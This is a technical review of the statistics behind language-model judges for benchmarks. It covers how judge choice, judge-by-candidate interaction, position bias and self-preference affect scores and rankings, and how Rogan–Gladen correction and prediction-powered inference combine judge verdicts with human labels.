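Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models answer the 80 MT-Bench questions ten times each. The same five models then judged every answer on a scale from 1 to 10. The team took the average of all five judges as its target and worked out how far a cheaper evaluation would stray from it:

Var(score) = σ²_item/n + σ²_gen/(n·m) + σ²_res/(n·m·K) + (σ²_judge/K) · (P − K)/(P − 1)

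Here n is the number of items, m the number of answers to each, K the number of judges and P the size of the panel from which they come. Most MT-Bench evaluations use 80 items, one answer and one judge. With GPT-5.2 as the candidate, the terms are:

| Source | What varies | Variance of a single score | Variance of the benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | How well GPT-5.2 does on different questions | 0.634 | 0.634/80 = 0.008 |
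| Generation | How good its answer to the same question is each time | 0.076 | 0.076/80 = 0.001 |
| Residual | Judge noise, and judges' reactions to particular questions and answers | 0.564 | 0.564/80 = 0.007 |
| Judge | How lenient each judge is towards GPT-5.2 on average | 0.339 | 0.339 |

The first three terms, which make up the noise, add up to 0.016. The judge term is 0.339, or about 95% of the total, because nothing divides it when there is only one judge. In points, the standard deviation is 0.13 for the noise and 0.58 for the judge term. Using 800 items would cut the noise variance to 0.0016 but leave the judge term at 0.339. The last factor in the formula falls to zero when K equals P, because an evaluation that uses all five judges has no error from choosing among them.

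Zhu and colleagues then measured how often each method, given five judgements per item, would rank a different model first than the full panel did. They repeated the draw 5,000 times. The variances below are for GPT-5.2 and come from their formulas, without the item term, which is the same for every method.

| Use of five judgements per item | Variance | Different model in first place |
|---|---|---|
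| Five answers, all scored by one judge | 0.341 | 51% |
| Five answers, each scored by a random judge | 0.0024 | 33% |
| One answer, scored by all five judges | 0.0024 | 27% |
| Five answers, with the judges taking turns | 0.0016 | 20% |

*CyclicJudge* is named after its method, in which judges take turns. This method works best because every judge contributes equally and every judgement goes to a new answer. If the budget allows only one judgement per item, the judges rotate across the items, so each of the five scores 16 of the 80 items. This takes no more calls than using a single judge.

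With 50 judgements per item, rotating judges put a different model first from the panel's choice in 0.2% of draws. Using a single judge did so in about half of draws, regardless of the number of judgements. Extra judgements gave a more precise estimate of that judge's opinion, but in many draws that opinion differed from the panel's.

### What cancels when one judge scores every candidate

The 95% figure describes one candidate's score taken alone. It overstates the danger to a ranking, because equal leniency towards every candidate cancels out of the gaps between them. The averages that Zhu and colleagues published for the two leading candidates show this cancellation at work:

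| Judge | Gemini 3 Flash's score | GPT-5.2's score | Gemini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 7.91 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.98 | 8.81 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.20 | 8.67 | −0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.88 | 9.71 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.68 | 8.49 | 0.19 |

GPT-5.2's score varies by 1.8 points depending on the judge, but four of the five judges put Gemini ahead by almost the same small amount. The fifth, GPT-5.2 itself, scores its own answers higher. If the judges' leniency towards one candidate had been unrelated to their leniency towards the other, the standard deviation of the gap across judges would have been √(0.339 + 0.435), or 0.88 points, instead of the observed 0.25.

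The same averages allow a rough split of the judge variance, which averages 0.53 across all five candidates. About 0.32 of this is general leniency or strictness, which cancels out when candidates are ranked, and the other 0.21 is candidate-by-judge interaction, which can change the ranking.

Two judges will show a large interaction with the candidates if one spreads its scores much more widely than the other, even where they agree about which candidate is better. Qwen scored all five candidates between 7.87 and 8.02, while Claude's scores ranged from 5.99 to 8.68.

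A single judge picked a different winner half the time because the top three candidates were within 0.14 points of one another on the panel's average, so a small interaction between judge and candidate could change the winner. Llama put Claude first, GPT-5.2 put itself first, and Qwen's scores were so close together that chance largely decided its winner. Zhu and colleagues also tested MindEval, a benchmark of simulated mental-health conversations on which the candidates' averages ran from 2.5 to 4.4 out of 5. Four of the five judges ranked the candidates identically, and a single judge picked a different winner only 20% of the time.

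### The ceiling with one judge

Anand built the cancellation into the analysis from the start. The experiment crossed 42 candidates (14 models, each with three prompt configurations) with nine judges, which scored every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The model of a single score is

X = μ + s + i + j + si + sj + ij + sij + e

where s is the candidate's overall level, i the easiness of the item, j the judge's leniency and e the judge noise. Pairs and triples of letters are interactions. When two candidates answer the same items and face the same judges, μ, i, j and ij are identical for both, so they disappear from the gap. The error variance that remains in each candidate's average is

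σ²_δ = σ²_si/n + σ²_sj/K + σ²_sij/(n·K) + σ²_e/(n·K·R)

for n items, K judges and R runs of each judge. Generation noise is part of σ²_si, because each candidate answered each item once. As in classical theory, reliability is the share of variance that comes from real differences between candidates:

reliability = σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_δ)

With one judge and an ever larger number of items, every error term shrinks towards zero except σ²_sj, which n doesn't divide. Reliability therefore approaches

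σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_sj)

and can't go higher. The algebra is standard. What Anand added was a measurement of where the ceiling lies for benchmarks that people use.

On MT-Bench questions with all nine judges, the ceiling was 0.600, well below the 0.8 that researchers conventionally want. The published variances (0.044 for candidates and, by implication, about 0.029 for the interaction) show how slowly extra items help a single judge:

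| Items | Reliability | Minimum detectable difference, on the 0–5 scale |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| 80 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Unlimited | 0.60 | 0.47 |

By the same arithmetic, two judges on 30 items reach about 0.59, and one judge would need several hundred items to match that. Such projections assume that averaging K judges divides the interaction variance by K. Anand tested this assumption and found that, across 60 random groupings of the judges for each group size and item set, the observed variance was 0.93 to 1.11 times the predicted variance.

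These minimum detectable differences are too small by Miller's standard, because Anand multiplies the standard error of the gap by 1.96 instead of 2.8. Using 2.8 would raise the 0.63 to 0.90.

### How far the ceiling moves

The ceiling depends on which judges a researcher would accept. Three of the nine judges were included for experimental reasons: a deliberately weak one, an old model of the kind many published papers had used, and a copy of another judge run through a different provider. Anand treats the other six, all recent models from two companies, as the more realistic panel.

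| Item set | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six judges | Judges needed for 0.8, from the nine | Judges needed for 0.8, from the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |
| Items chosen to separate candidates | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |

The last two columns assume 30 items and three runs of each judge. With six good judges, a single judge can reach 0.8 on three of the four sets if there are enough items. MT-Bench falls just short, but its 95% interval of 0.68 to 0.87 includes 0.8. The claim that one judge can never be reliable enough is therefore wrong for most of these item sets, although there is always a ceiling on a single judge's reliability.

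It also depends on the candidates, because the formula includes σ²_s. The 42 candidates ranged from 2024 models to the current frontier. When only ten frontier models were compared, differences between them accounted for 2.8% of the variance in scores on MT-Bench and 15.7% on Arena-Hard. Neighbours in the top ten were about 0.01 points apart, and Anand estimates a 45% to 49% chance that a single judge would put them in the wrong order, which using three judges barely reduced.

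Better instructions for the judge also raised the ceiling. The main experiment used one generic rubric for all the item sets. When Anand gave the judges MT-Bench's own template, 1-to-10 scale and reference answers for maths, reasoning and coding, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798 on matched data with eight judges. (The match with the six-judge figure is a coincidence.) The number of judges needed for 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. These features all changed together, so the experiment can't show which one helped.

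A decision study can find the best mix of items, judges and runs for a fixed number of calls. On MT-Bench questions, the best use of 120 calls per candidate was 30 items with four judges, and the best use of 1,080 was 108 items with ten judges. One run per judge was best at every number of calls that Anand examined. When another judge is available, adding its verdict reduces judge noise as much as a repeat run of the same judge would, and it also reduces the interaction.

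### Does pairwise comparison remove the problem?

Anand also had four judges compare 12 candidates with a fixed opponent, GPT-4o mini, on 24 items, with each pair of answers in both orders. The ceiling rose to 0.986, with a 95% interval from 0.934 to 1.000. When judges only had to say which answer was better, they hardly differed in which candidates they favoured.

That figure is partly due to how unequal the candidates were. They included GPT-3.5 Turbo, and their win rates ranged from 10% to 87%. Without the 2023 models, the ceiling was still between 0.954 and 0.974. Pairwise comparison was clearly the more reliable method here, but a ceiling near 1 doesn't mean that one judge can separate closely matched candidates. The interaction variance was 0.0011, small next to the 0.080 for candidates, but it still implies a minimum detectable difference of about 9 percentage points with one judge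 and unlimited items.

Pairwise comparison also introduces position bias. On average, a candidate won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Like general leniency, this average advantage cancels out of the gaps between candidates if every candidate's answer comes first. But the advantage varied across candidates, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25, and this variation doesn't cancel. Judging every pair in both orders balances it but doubles the number of judgments.

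*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) offers some independent support for the pairwise format. The study used judges to predict the ability of 16 models. Changing the judge shifted the mean squared error of the predictions by a median of 0.30, while the gap between pairwise and pointwise judging was 0.78.

Other experiments show large candidate-by-judge interactions in pairwise comparisons, however. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges re-judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests between nine strong models from 2025, with the answers in both orders. For each judge, they calculated how many percentage points better each company's models did than under the human votes on the same contests:

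| Judge | Anthropic's models | Google's models | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 |

Comparing two judges cancels out the human votes, and on that comparison GPT-6 Luna was about 35 points more favourable to Anthropic's models than Claude Haiku was. Haiku marked down its own company's models and Luna favoured a competitor's, so the judges were not simply favouring their own companies. Luna ran with reasoning turned off, which may explain some of its behaviour, but Opus and Haiku also differed by about 20 points.

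The choice of candidate models probably explains much of the conflict with the 0.986. A strong model's answer beats GPT-3.5 Turbo's by almost any standard, so judges with different criteria will agree. When both models are strong, the verdict depends more on the judge's criteria. Anand's four judges may also have been unusually alike.

### When the level of the score matters

General leniency doesn't cancel when the score itself is the result, as in the share of a model's answers that are safe. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, examined this case with AILuminate, a safety benchmark that covers 12 kinds of hazard. The analysis used 141 items, each consisting of a prompt and one of four models' responses to it. Three judges classified them under five wordings of the instructions, with eight runs of each. The variance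 of the average safety rating came from these sources:

| Source | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between items in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Item-by-judge interaction | 16.7% |
| Prompt-by-judge interaction | 12.4% |
| Repeated runs | under 0.5% |

The terms that involve the judge add up to 73%, and their total stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing left out any one judge. Repeated runs contribute little, partly because averaging has already divided their variance by the number of items and runs.

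Averaging over 141 items also makes the item-by-judge interaction look smaller than it is, because it divides the interaction variance by 141 but leaves the variance from judges' general strictness unchanged. Undoing that division suggests that, on a single item, the interaction variance is about 50 times as large as the strictness variance. The judges were therefore fairly close in how often they called responses unsafe, but often disagreed about which ones. About 94% of the ratings were "safe", and the disagreement was mostly about whether the model had adequately refused a harmful request.

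A decision study found that, compared with one judge and one prompt, three judges and three prompts would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many calls. Using all five prompts and eight runs would cut it by only about another 5%, with 120 times the original number of calls.

These percentages don't measure how reliable the ranking of the four models is. The largest term, general strictness, would cancel out of a ranking, and Messing notes that the analysis doesn't separate out the candidate-by-judge interaction. The 43.8% is a reason for caution about absolute claims, such as "this model is 94% safe", more than about comparisons between models.

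### Swapping one judge for another

In a simpler experiment, Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. Four judges each ran ten times at temperature 0 on answers from ten candidates, so the effect of changing the judge can be compared with the effect of re-running it. Agreement between rankings is measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair the same way and 0 when they agree on half the pairs.

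On Arena-Hard, the average tau between two runs of the same judge was 0.90 to 0.98, while the tau between two different judges was 0.42 to 0.87. At 0.42, the judges order 29% of the pairs differently. Even replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 reordered about 5 of the 45 pairs, a tau of 0.78. A length limit truncated some of the longer Arena-Hard answers, and Ayyagari warns that this affects the figures. On AlpacaEval, different judges agreed much more closely, with a tau between 0.87 and 0.96.

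Ayyagari then listed 15 expected orderings, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, 12 of them held in all ten runs, but only 8 held with every judge that tested them, so a result that is consistent across one judge's runs may not hold with another judge.

The study also separates item-sampling noise, which comes from the limited sample of prompts, from judge noise. With Gemini as the judge, item-sampling noise alone made 6 of the 9 pairs of neighbours on the Arena-Hard ranking too close to call, and judge noise alone made 3 too close to call. With both sources together the count was still 6, since judge noise mostly affected pairs that were already unclear. Across all four judges and both benchmarks, adding judge noise never made more than one further pair too close to call.

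Han and Kim predicted that their judges' rankings would stay close to the ranking from human votes, with a median tau above 0.8, but the median was 0.67. Individual judges ranged from 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna to 0.89 for Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite. A majority vote of all five judges reached 0.78. Combining judges reduces the risk of relying on a poor one, but it can do worse than using a good judge alone.

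Collecting more verdicts did not make up for a poor choice of judge. On 23 pairs of models with a clear human preference, Haiku and Flash-Lite almost always settled on the same winner as the human voters with only 25 verdicts. Luna did not on 16 of the 23 pairs, even with up to 100 verdicts.

On many benchmarks, by contrast, the judge barely affects the ranking. In *ARE-bench* (2026), a test of research agents, a DeepSeek judge and a Qwen judge gave the same pass or fail on 93% of 9,874 checklist items. Qwen passed what DeepSeek failed in 648 of the 715 disagreements, so the two differed mostly in leniency. Rank correlations among three judges ranged from 0.93 to 0.96 on one of the benchmark's two measures and averaged 0.90 on the other. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, two replacement judges were more lenient than the original by a roughly constant amount, and their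 rankings correlated with the original one at 0.92 and 0.94.

*UniCoRn* (2026), a benchmark of ways to compress and rerank documents, re-judged its answers with a second model. The rank correlation between the two judges was at least 0.93 across 15 datasets. In *Pander Score* (2026), which measures how readily models defer to a user's opinion, replacing the judges did not reverse any statistically significant ordering, although a few pairs were no longer significantly different. *TutorCaseBench* (2026), which tests AI tutors on difficult classroom situations, also reports consistent results with other judges.

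It probably helps that several of these benchmarks ask the judge narrow questions, such as whether an answer meets a listed criterion, which leave less room for taste than asking which of two answers is better. It probably also helps that candidates can be far apart, as in *TutorCaseBench*, where success rates ran from 31.7% to 55.8%. Rank correlation across such a range can be high even when adjacent candidates swap ranks, so it supports the broad order more than any particular rank.

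How much a ranking depends on the judge also varies with the score used. In *Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark of personalised assistants, the ranking on the main accuracy score was reasonably stable when the judge changed, but the ranking on a narrower score, for questions with an answer, was more sensitive. A team that checks one score with a second judge therefore can't assume that its other scores are equally stable.

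Running the same judge through a different provider adds far less disagreement than switching to another model. Anand's duplicate judge, which had the same weights but a different provider, added between 1.4% and 5.0% as much disagreement as distinct current models did. A separate panel of five open-weight judges was compared after adjusting for how widely each one spread its scores. Models from different families disagreed 2.2 times as much as models from the same family, so two versions of one model are a weak check on each other.

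### Is disagreement between judges bias or uncertainty?

A judge's consistent offset from the panel average is bias in that judge, but it also adds uncertainty when another judge could have been chosen. When Gemini 3 Flash judges GPT-5.2's answers on MT-Bench, its average is 0.99 points above the panel's, while Qwen 2.5 7B's is 0.81 below. Each offset keeps its direction when the judge runs again, so it is bias by the definition used for a single judge. The variance formula includes the 0.339 only because Zhu and colleagues treat the judge as drawn at random from the five. Once Gemini is fixed as a benchmark's judge, that source of variation is gone and the offset is a constant +0.99.

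In generalizability theory, researchers treat a facet such as the judges as either random or fixed. Judges are random if they are a sample of those a researcher would accept, in which case their disagreement counts as error, and fixed if these particular judges define the measurement. In Kishore's simulated example, treating the three models as fixed raises reliability from 0.93 to 0.98 with the same scores. The higher figure is legitimate, but it supports only the narrower claim that these three models would rate the texts this way again.

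Messing treats the judges as fixed in the statistical model, because people choose them deliberately, but adds their disagreement to the confidence interval. The resulting intervals suit a claim about judges in general but are too wide for a claim about one fixed panel, where they contain the true value 99% to 100% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

Most benchmark claims call for the wider interval. A leaderboard may name its judge, but readers take "A beats B" to mean that A gives better answers, and they would be surprised to learn that an equally good judge reverses the result. A team that tracks its own model from week to week with the same unchanged judge has more reason to treat that judge as fixed. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) point out in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that if the judge does change, a different score could mean that the new judge is more accurate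 or only that it is biased in another way.

Errors that all the judges share remain in the panel's average but don't show up as disagreement or uncertainty. Kishore built such an error into the simulation by having all three models reward length, at 0.23 points for each standard deviation of extra words. The error was not visible in the reliability figures or in the overall agreement with human raters.

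Real panels also show signs of shared errors. Han and Kim found that Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all contradicted the human vote in 15.8% of the contests where each of them picked a winner, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements with the vote had been independent. Some of this must come from the voters, because each contest has only one vote, and every competent judge will contradict an eccentric one. But Haiku and Flash-Lite, which come from different companies, also reached the same wrong conclusion on one of the 23 pairs of models, where many votes had been averaged. Only the human votes distinguished their agreement on that pair from their agreement on the 22 they got right.

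## What comparison with human labels adds

Running a judge again can't expose a mistake it makes every time. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that such mistakes can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge marks 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing each candidate's answers with its own, and its own answers are right on 80. Candidate A gets those 80 right and 5 more, while candidate B gets those 80 right and 10 more. On the other 20 questions, the judge gives a point for each wrong answer, because it matches the judge's own, and none for a right one. A therefore scores 95 and B only 90, and every repeat run would give the same result. Checking against the correct answers would show that A got 85 right and B got 90.

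Human labels can also show whether a pattern in a judge's preferences is an error. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a method that removes the influence of length from a judge's preferences. On SummEval, where people also gave longer summaries higher scores, the method lowered the judge's success rate at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43.

Researchers often report the share of verdicts on which the judge and people agree, but this figure is a poor guide to the accuracy of the final score. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 90% agreement can put a candidate's score as much as 10 points too high or too low, depending on whether its mistakes are all lenient or all strict. In the worst case, it could reverse a gap of nearly 20 points between two candidates. Correcting the score therefore requires measuring the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately.

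### From human labels to a corrected score

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests.

Suppose people label 200 randomly chosen answers from one candidate and find 120 correct and 80 wrong. The judge accepts 108 of the 120 correct answers, so its sensitivity is 0.90. It rejects 56 of the 80 wrong ones, so its specificity is 0.70, and Youden's J is 0.60. The judge then grades 1,000 more answers from the same candidate and accepts 630 of them.

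The raw score is 63%. The Rogan–Gladen correction inverts the earlier formula for the expected score, subtracting the judge's 30% acceptance rate for wrong answers and dividing by J:

θ̂ = (p̂ + q̂0 − 1) / (q̂0 + q̂1 − 1) = (0.63 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.55

The hats mark estimates. Because q̂0 and q̂1 come from a limited number of labels, the confidence interval has to count their uncertainty as well as that of the raw score:

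Var(θ̂) ≈ [p̂(1 − p̂)/n + (1 − θ̂)²·q̂0(1 − q̂0)/m0 + θ̂²·q̂1(1 − q̂1)/m1] / J²

Here n is the number of answers that only the judge graded, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the human-labelled set. The three terms in the brackets are 0.00023, 0.00053 and 0.00023. Dividing their sum by 0.36 gives a variance of 0.0028 and a standard error of 5.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from 45% to 65%. Lee and colleagues add small adjustments for limited samples, which change the interval to 44% to 65%. The usual interval for the raw score, calculated as if the judge made no errors, would be 60% to 66%.

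About three-quarters of the variance comes from the human-labelled set. Having the judge grade a million answers instead of 1,000 would narrow the margin only from about 10 points to 9. Adding human labels would help more, especially labels for wrong answers, which account for the largest part of the variance. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then choosing how many more right and wrong answers to label.

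A test of the method on Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, estimated the win rates of six models from 2023. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

### Starting from the labels instead

In the example, the candidate's accuracy was 60% when estimated from the 200 human labels alone, with a standard error of 3.5 points. Adding 1,000 verdicts from the judge raised the standard error to 5.2 points, because the correction uses the labels only to estimate the judge's reliability and not the candidate's accuracy directly.

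Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the human result and uses the judge to adjust it. Fiedler writes a refined version, PPI++, as

θ̂ = Ȳ + λ(p̂_new − p̂_labelled)

Ȳ is the accuracy on the labelled answers, here 60%. The judge accepted 132 of those 200 answers, or 66%, but only 63% of the new ones. This suggests that the labelled sample was slightly better than usual by chance, so the estimate should come down. The weight λ sets how far. PPI++ chooses the value that minimises the variance, which depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the labels:

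λ = Cov(label, verdict) / [(1 + m/n)·Var(verdict)]

where m is the number of labelled answers. In this example λ is 0.53. The other methods amount to different choices of λ:

| Method | λ | Estimated accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0 | 60.0% | 3.5 points |
| PPI++ | 0.53 | 58.4% | 2.9 points |
| Original PPI | 1 | 57.0% | 3.3 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1/J = 1.67 | 55.0% | 5.2 points |

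If the judge were useless, λ would be close to zero and PPI++ would return nearly the same estimate as the human labels alone, while Rogan–Gladen would divide by a number close to zero.

An advantage of Rogan–Gladen is that the labelled answers can be better or worse, on average, than the new ones. Lee and colleagues simulated a candidate with a true accuracy of 50% on new items and labelled sets with accuracies from 25% to 75%. The original PPI estimate was biased whenever the two accuracies differed, but the Rogan–Gladen estimate was not. A team could therefore use one labelled set for both easier and harder items, as long as the judge's error rates stayed the same.

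### Removing bias adds uncertainty

The variance of the Rogan–Gladen estimate grows as 1/J², so the correction is least precise for the least accurate judges, whose scores need the most correction. The table shows a candidate with a true accuracy of 80%, using 1,000 answers graded by the judge, 100 answers that humans labeled correct and 100 that they labeled wrong. It assumes the judge is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers. "Typical error" combines bias and chance.

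| Judge's accuracy | J | Typical error, raw score | Typical error, corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 6.2 points | 3.5 points |
| 80% | 0.6 | 12.1 points | 6.0 points |
| 70% | 0.4 | 18.1 points | 10.2 points |
| 60% | 0.2 | 24.1 points | 21.7 points |

With the worst judge, the correction replaces a large bias with a random error almost as large. When there is less bias to remove, the correction can increase the typical error. If the candidate's true accuracy were 60%, for example, the 70% judge's score would have a typical error of 6.2 points before correction and 9.2 points after.

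When a judge's mistakes are independent from run to run, majority voting can raise J. With five votes per answer, the 70% judge would be right 84% of the time, and the corrected score's typical error would fall from 10.2 points to 5.0, provided the judge also votes five times on each labelled answer.

### Borrowing another candidate's error rates

Labelling a new set of answers for every candidate is expensive, so it is tempting to measure the judge's error rates once and use them for all candidates. When two candidates share the same error rates, q̂0 cancels out of the comparison:

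corrected gap = raw gap / J

As long as J is positive, a shared correction can only enlarge the raw gap between the candidates, so it cannot reverse their order even when the judge has ranked them wrongly.

Fiedler first tested this in simulations where one candidate was truly 5 points better. The judge's J was 0.3 for the weaker candidate and between 0.3 and 0.6 for the stronger one. At the largest difference in J, the shared correction was more biased than the raw scores, and its intervals contained the true gap less often. PPI++, with separate labels for each candidate, performed much better.

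The biology questions from MMLU-Pro gave a worse result. Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but Mistral Large, as the judge, wrongly rejected about 25% of Gemma's correct answers and only 1% of Qwen's. Fiedler compared several ways of estimating Gemma's lead:

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
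| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The gap was already in the wrong direction, and the shared correction nearly tripled it by dividing it by Qwen's J of 0.38. The correction's interval allows for error in measuring Qwen's rates, but not for any difference between Qwen's rates and Gemma's. Using separate rates removed the false confidence but made the interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated Gemma's lead. With such a poor judge, it relies mostly on the human-labelled questions, where that lead seems to have been larger by chance.

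Correcting the scores can also spoil an accurate comparison. On law questions, Mistral Large's raw scores for both candidates were about 39 points too high. The two errors nearly cancelled, so the measured gap was 2.5 points and the true gap 2.6. The shared correction changed the measured gap to 12.6 points.

These results show why a team can't remove the bias first and then calculate the uncertainty as if the correction were exact. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each candidate, and the difference between the two values, with confidence intervals. But a small difference doesn't prove that it's safe to use the same correction for both candidates. On maths, where the difference in J could have been chance, the shared correction widened the false gap from 4.6 points to 8.9, and the confidence interval excluded the true value.

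### How many labels a judge can save

Since PPI++ needs labels for every candidate, the practical question is how many a judge can replace. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for right-or-wrong scoring with randomly chosen labels, no unbiased method has a lower variance than PPI++ with the best λ. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, it multiplies the effective number of labels by at most

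1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. In the example with 200 labels, ρ² is 0.385, so the labels can do the work of about 325 at most.

Their main theorem shows that if the judge agrees with the true labels no more often than the candidate is right, ρ² can't exceed one half, so the judge can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. For example, suppose a candidate answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge is 90% accurate on both correct and wrong answers. The judge will reject 45 of the 50 wrong answers and 95 of the correct ones, so about two-thirds of its rejections are mistakes. Combining this judge with human labels gives only as much precision as having about 1.3 times as many labels.

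In tests on MT-Bench and MMLU (an easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro), a judge could not halve the number of human labels needed, except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's token probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts reduced the number further, but not by more than half in total for candidates near the frontier.

Those models are old, but the theorem applies to any judge. It matters less when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, as it may be when the judge has a reference solution. If a judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the candidate, the limit rises from 2 to 20.

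Results with newer models are also modest. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models check one another's answers, for a total of 56 pairs of judge and candidate. They calculated whether a Rogan–Gladen correction would need fewer human labels than having people check the candidate's answers directly. It would for 6 of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro and for none on MMMU-Pro, a similar test with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers on MMLU-Pro correctly, yet correcting its verdicts would have taken four times as many human labels as using no judge.

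Lee and colleagues similarly concluded that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity has to be right at least 85% of the time before their correction can beat using the human labels directly. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, even GPT-4.1 mini was good enough.

These comparisons somewhat understate how much judges can help, because PPI++ makes better use of the same labels. But PPI++ can't help much when the judge's scores correlate weakly with the human labels. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared judges' scores with workers' ratings in a study of AI on occupational tasks. The best judge's scores explained 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. By Dorner and colleagues' formula, using those scores would improve precision by at most as much as adding 9% more labels. In practice, the estimates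 that used the judge were typically no more precise than those from the ratings alone, and their confidence intervals were wider.

### When people disagree

All these methods treat the human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disagreements. If the labels contain mistakes, the correction can make a perfect judge's scores less accurate. Suppose half the answers in the labelled set are correct, and people mislabel 10% of the whole set at random. A perfect judge will appear to have a J of 0.8, and the correction will raise an accurate score from 70% to 75%.

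A judge and human raters can disagree without either being wrong. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied questions on which one person may consider several ratings reasonable, which they call rating indeterminacy. For example, "You absolute donkey" could reasonably be rated "toxic" or "not toxic" if nothing shows whether the writer and reader are friends. Suppose every rater, including the judge, would mark both labels as defensible. When only one is allowed, 70% of people choose "not toxic", while the judge outputs "toxic" in 70% of its runs. A standard comparison would count the judge's usual verdict as wrong and its 30% flip rate as unreliability, even though the judge and the people would have agreed completely if the instructions had asked for every defensible rating.

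A judge's verdicts may therefore vary because the instructions are unclear. To check, one could ask the judge several times to list every defensible rating. If it lists both "toxic" and "not toxic" every time, the instructions are unclear. If it lists only "toxic" on some runs and only "not toxic" on others, the judge is unstable.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers can't tell from forced choices alone which ratings people considered defensible, unless the instructions cover every case where more than one rating is defensible. A "maybe" option for comments that fit both descriptions would solve the problem here.

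They then tested eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, asking each model ten times per item for a single rating and for all reasonable ratings. On a toxicity task, the standard comparison ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh. Judged by the full sets of reasonable ratings, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions about what to filter matched people's 30% less well.

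The existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often someone who chose one rating would also have accepted another. They tried a range of values based on the models' own behaviour. The results show how badly the standard method could fail, but not how often it does. For a firmer test, researchers would need to ask people for every rating they would accept. A small sample might be enough, since in the simulations 100 items with both a forced choice and a full set of acceptable ratings worked almost as well as complete data.

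Human experts can also be less consistent than language models. Anand compared the two on SummEval, where three experts and five crowd workers had rated the same summaries, produced by 16 systems from 100 articles. For each kind of rater, the table gives the ratio of the candidate-by-judge interaction to the real differences between systems. The last column gives the reliability ceiling calculated from that ratio.

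| Raters | Interaction variance divided by system variance | Highest reliability with one rater |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judges | 0.07–0.13 | 0.88–0.93 |
| Experts | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Crowd workers | 0.67 | 0.60 |

By this measure, language models are more interchangeable with one another than experts are. Anand cautions that the data cover one aspect of quality in one dated summarisation task and probably make the judges look better than they are.

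Greater reliability also did little to bring the judges closer to the experts. Going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but Kendall's tau with the experts' ranking rose only from 0.60 to 0.71. In all of Anand's combinations of judges and articles, the judges found only 23% to 32% of the human raters' top three systems, compared with 19% by guessing. Noise in the human ratings may explain some of this, particularly if the best systems were close together. But by the same formula, the average of three experts could have a reliability of up to 0.90. Noise therefore probably isn't the whole explanation, and the judges seem to share a standard that only partly matches the experts'.

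## Whether knowing the uncertainty improves the verdict

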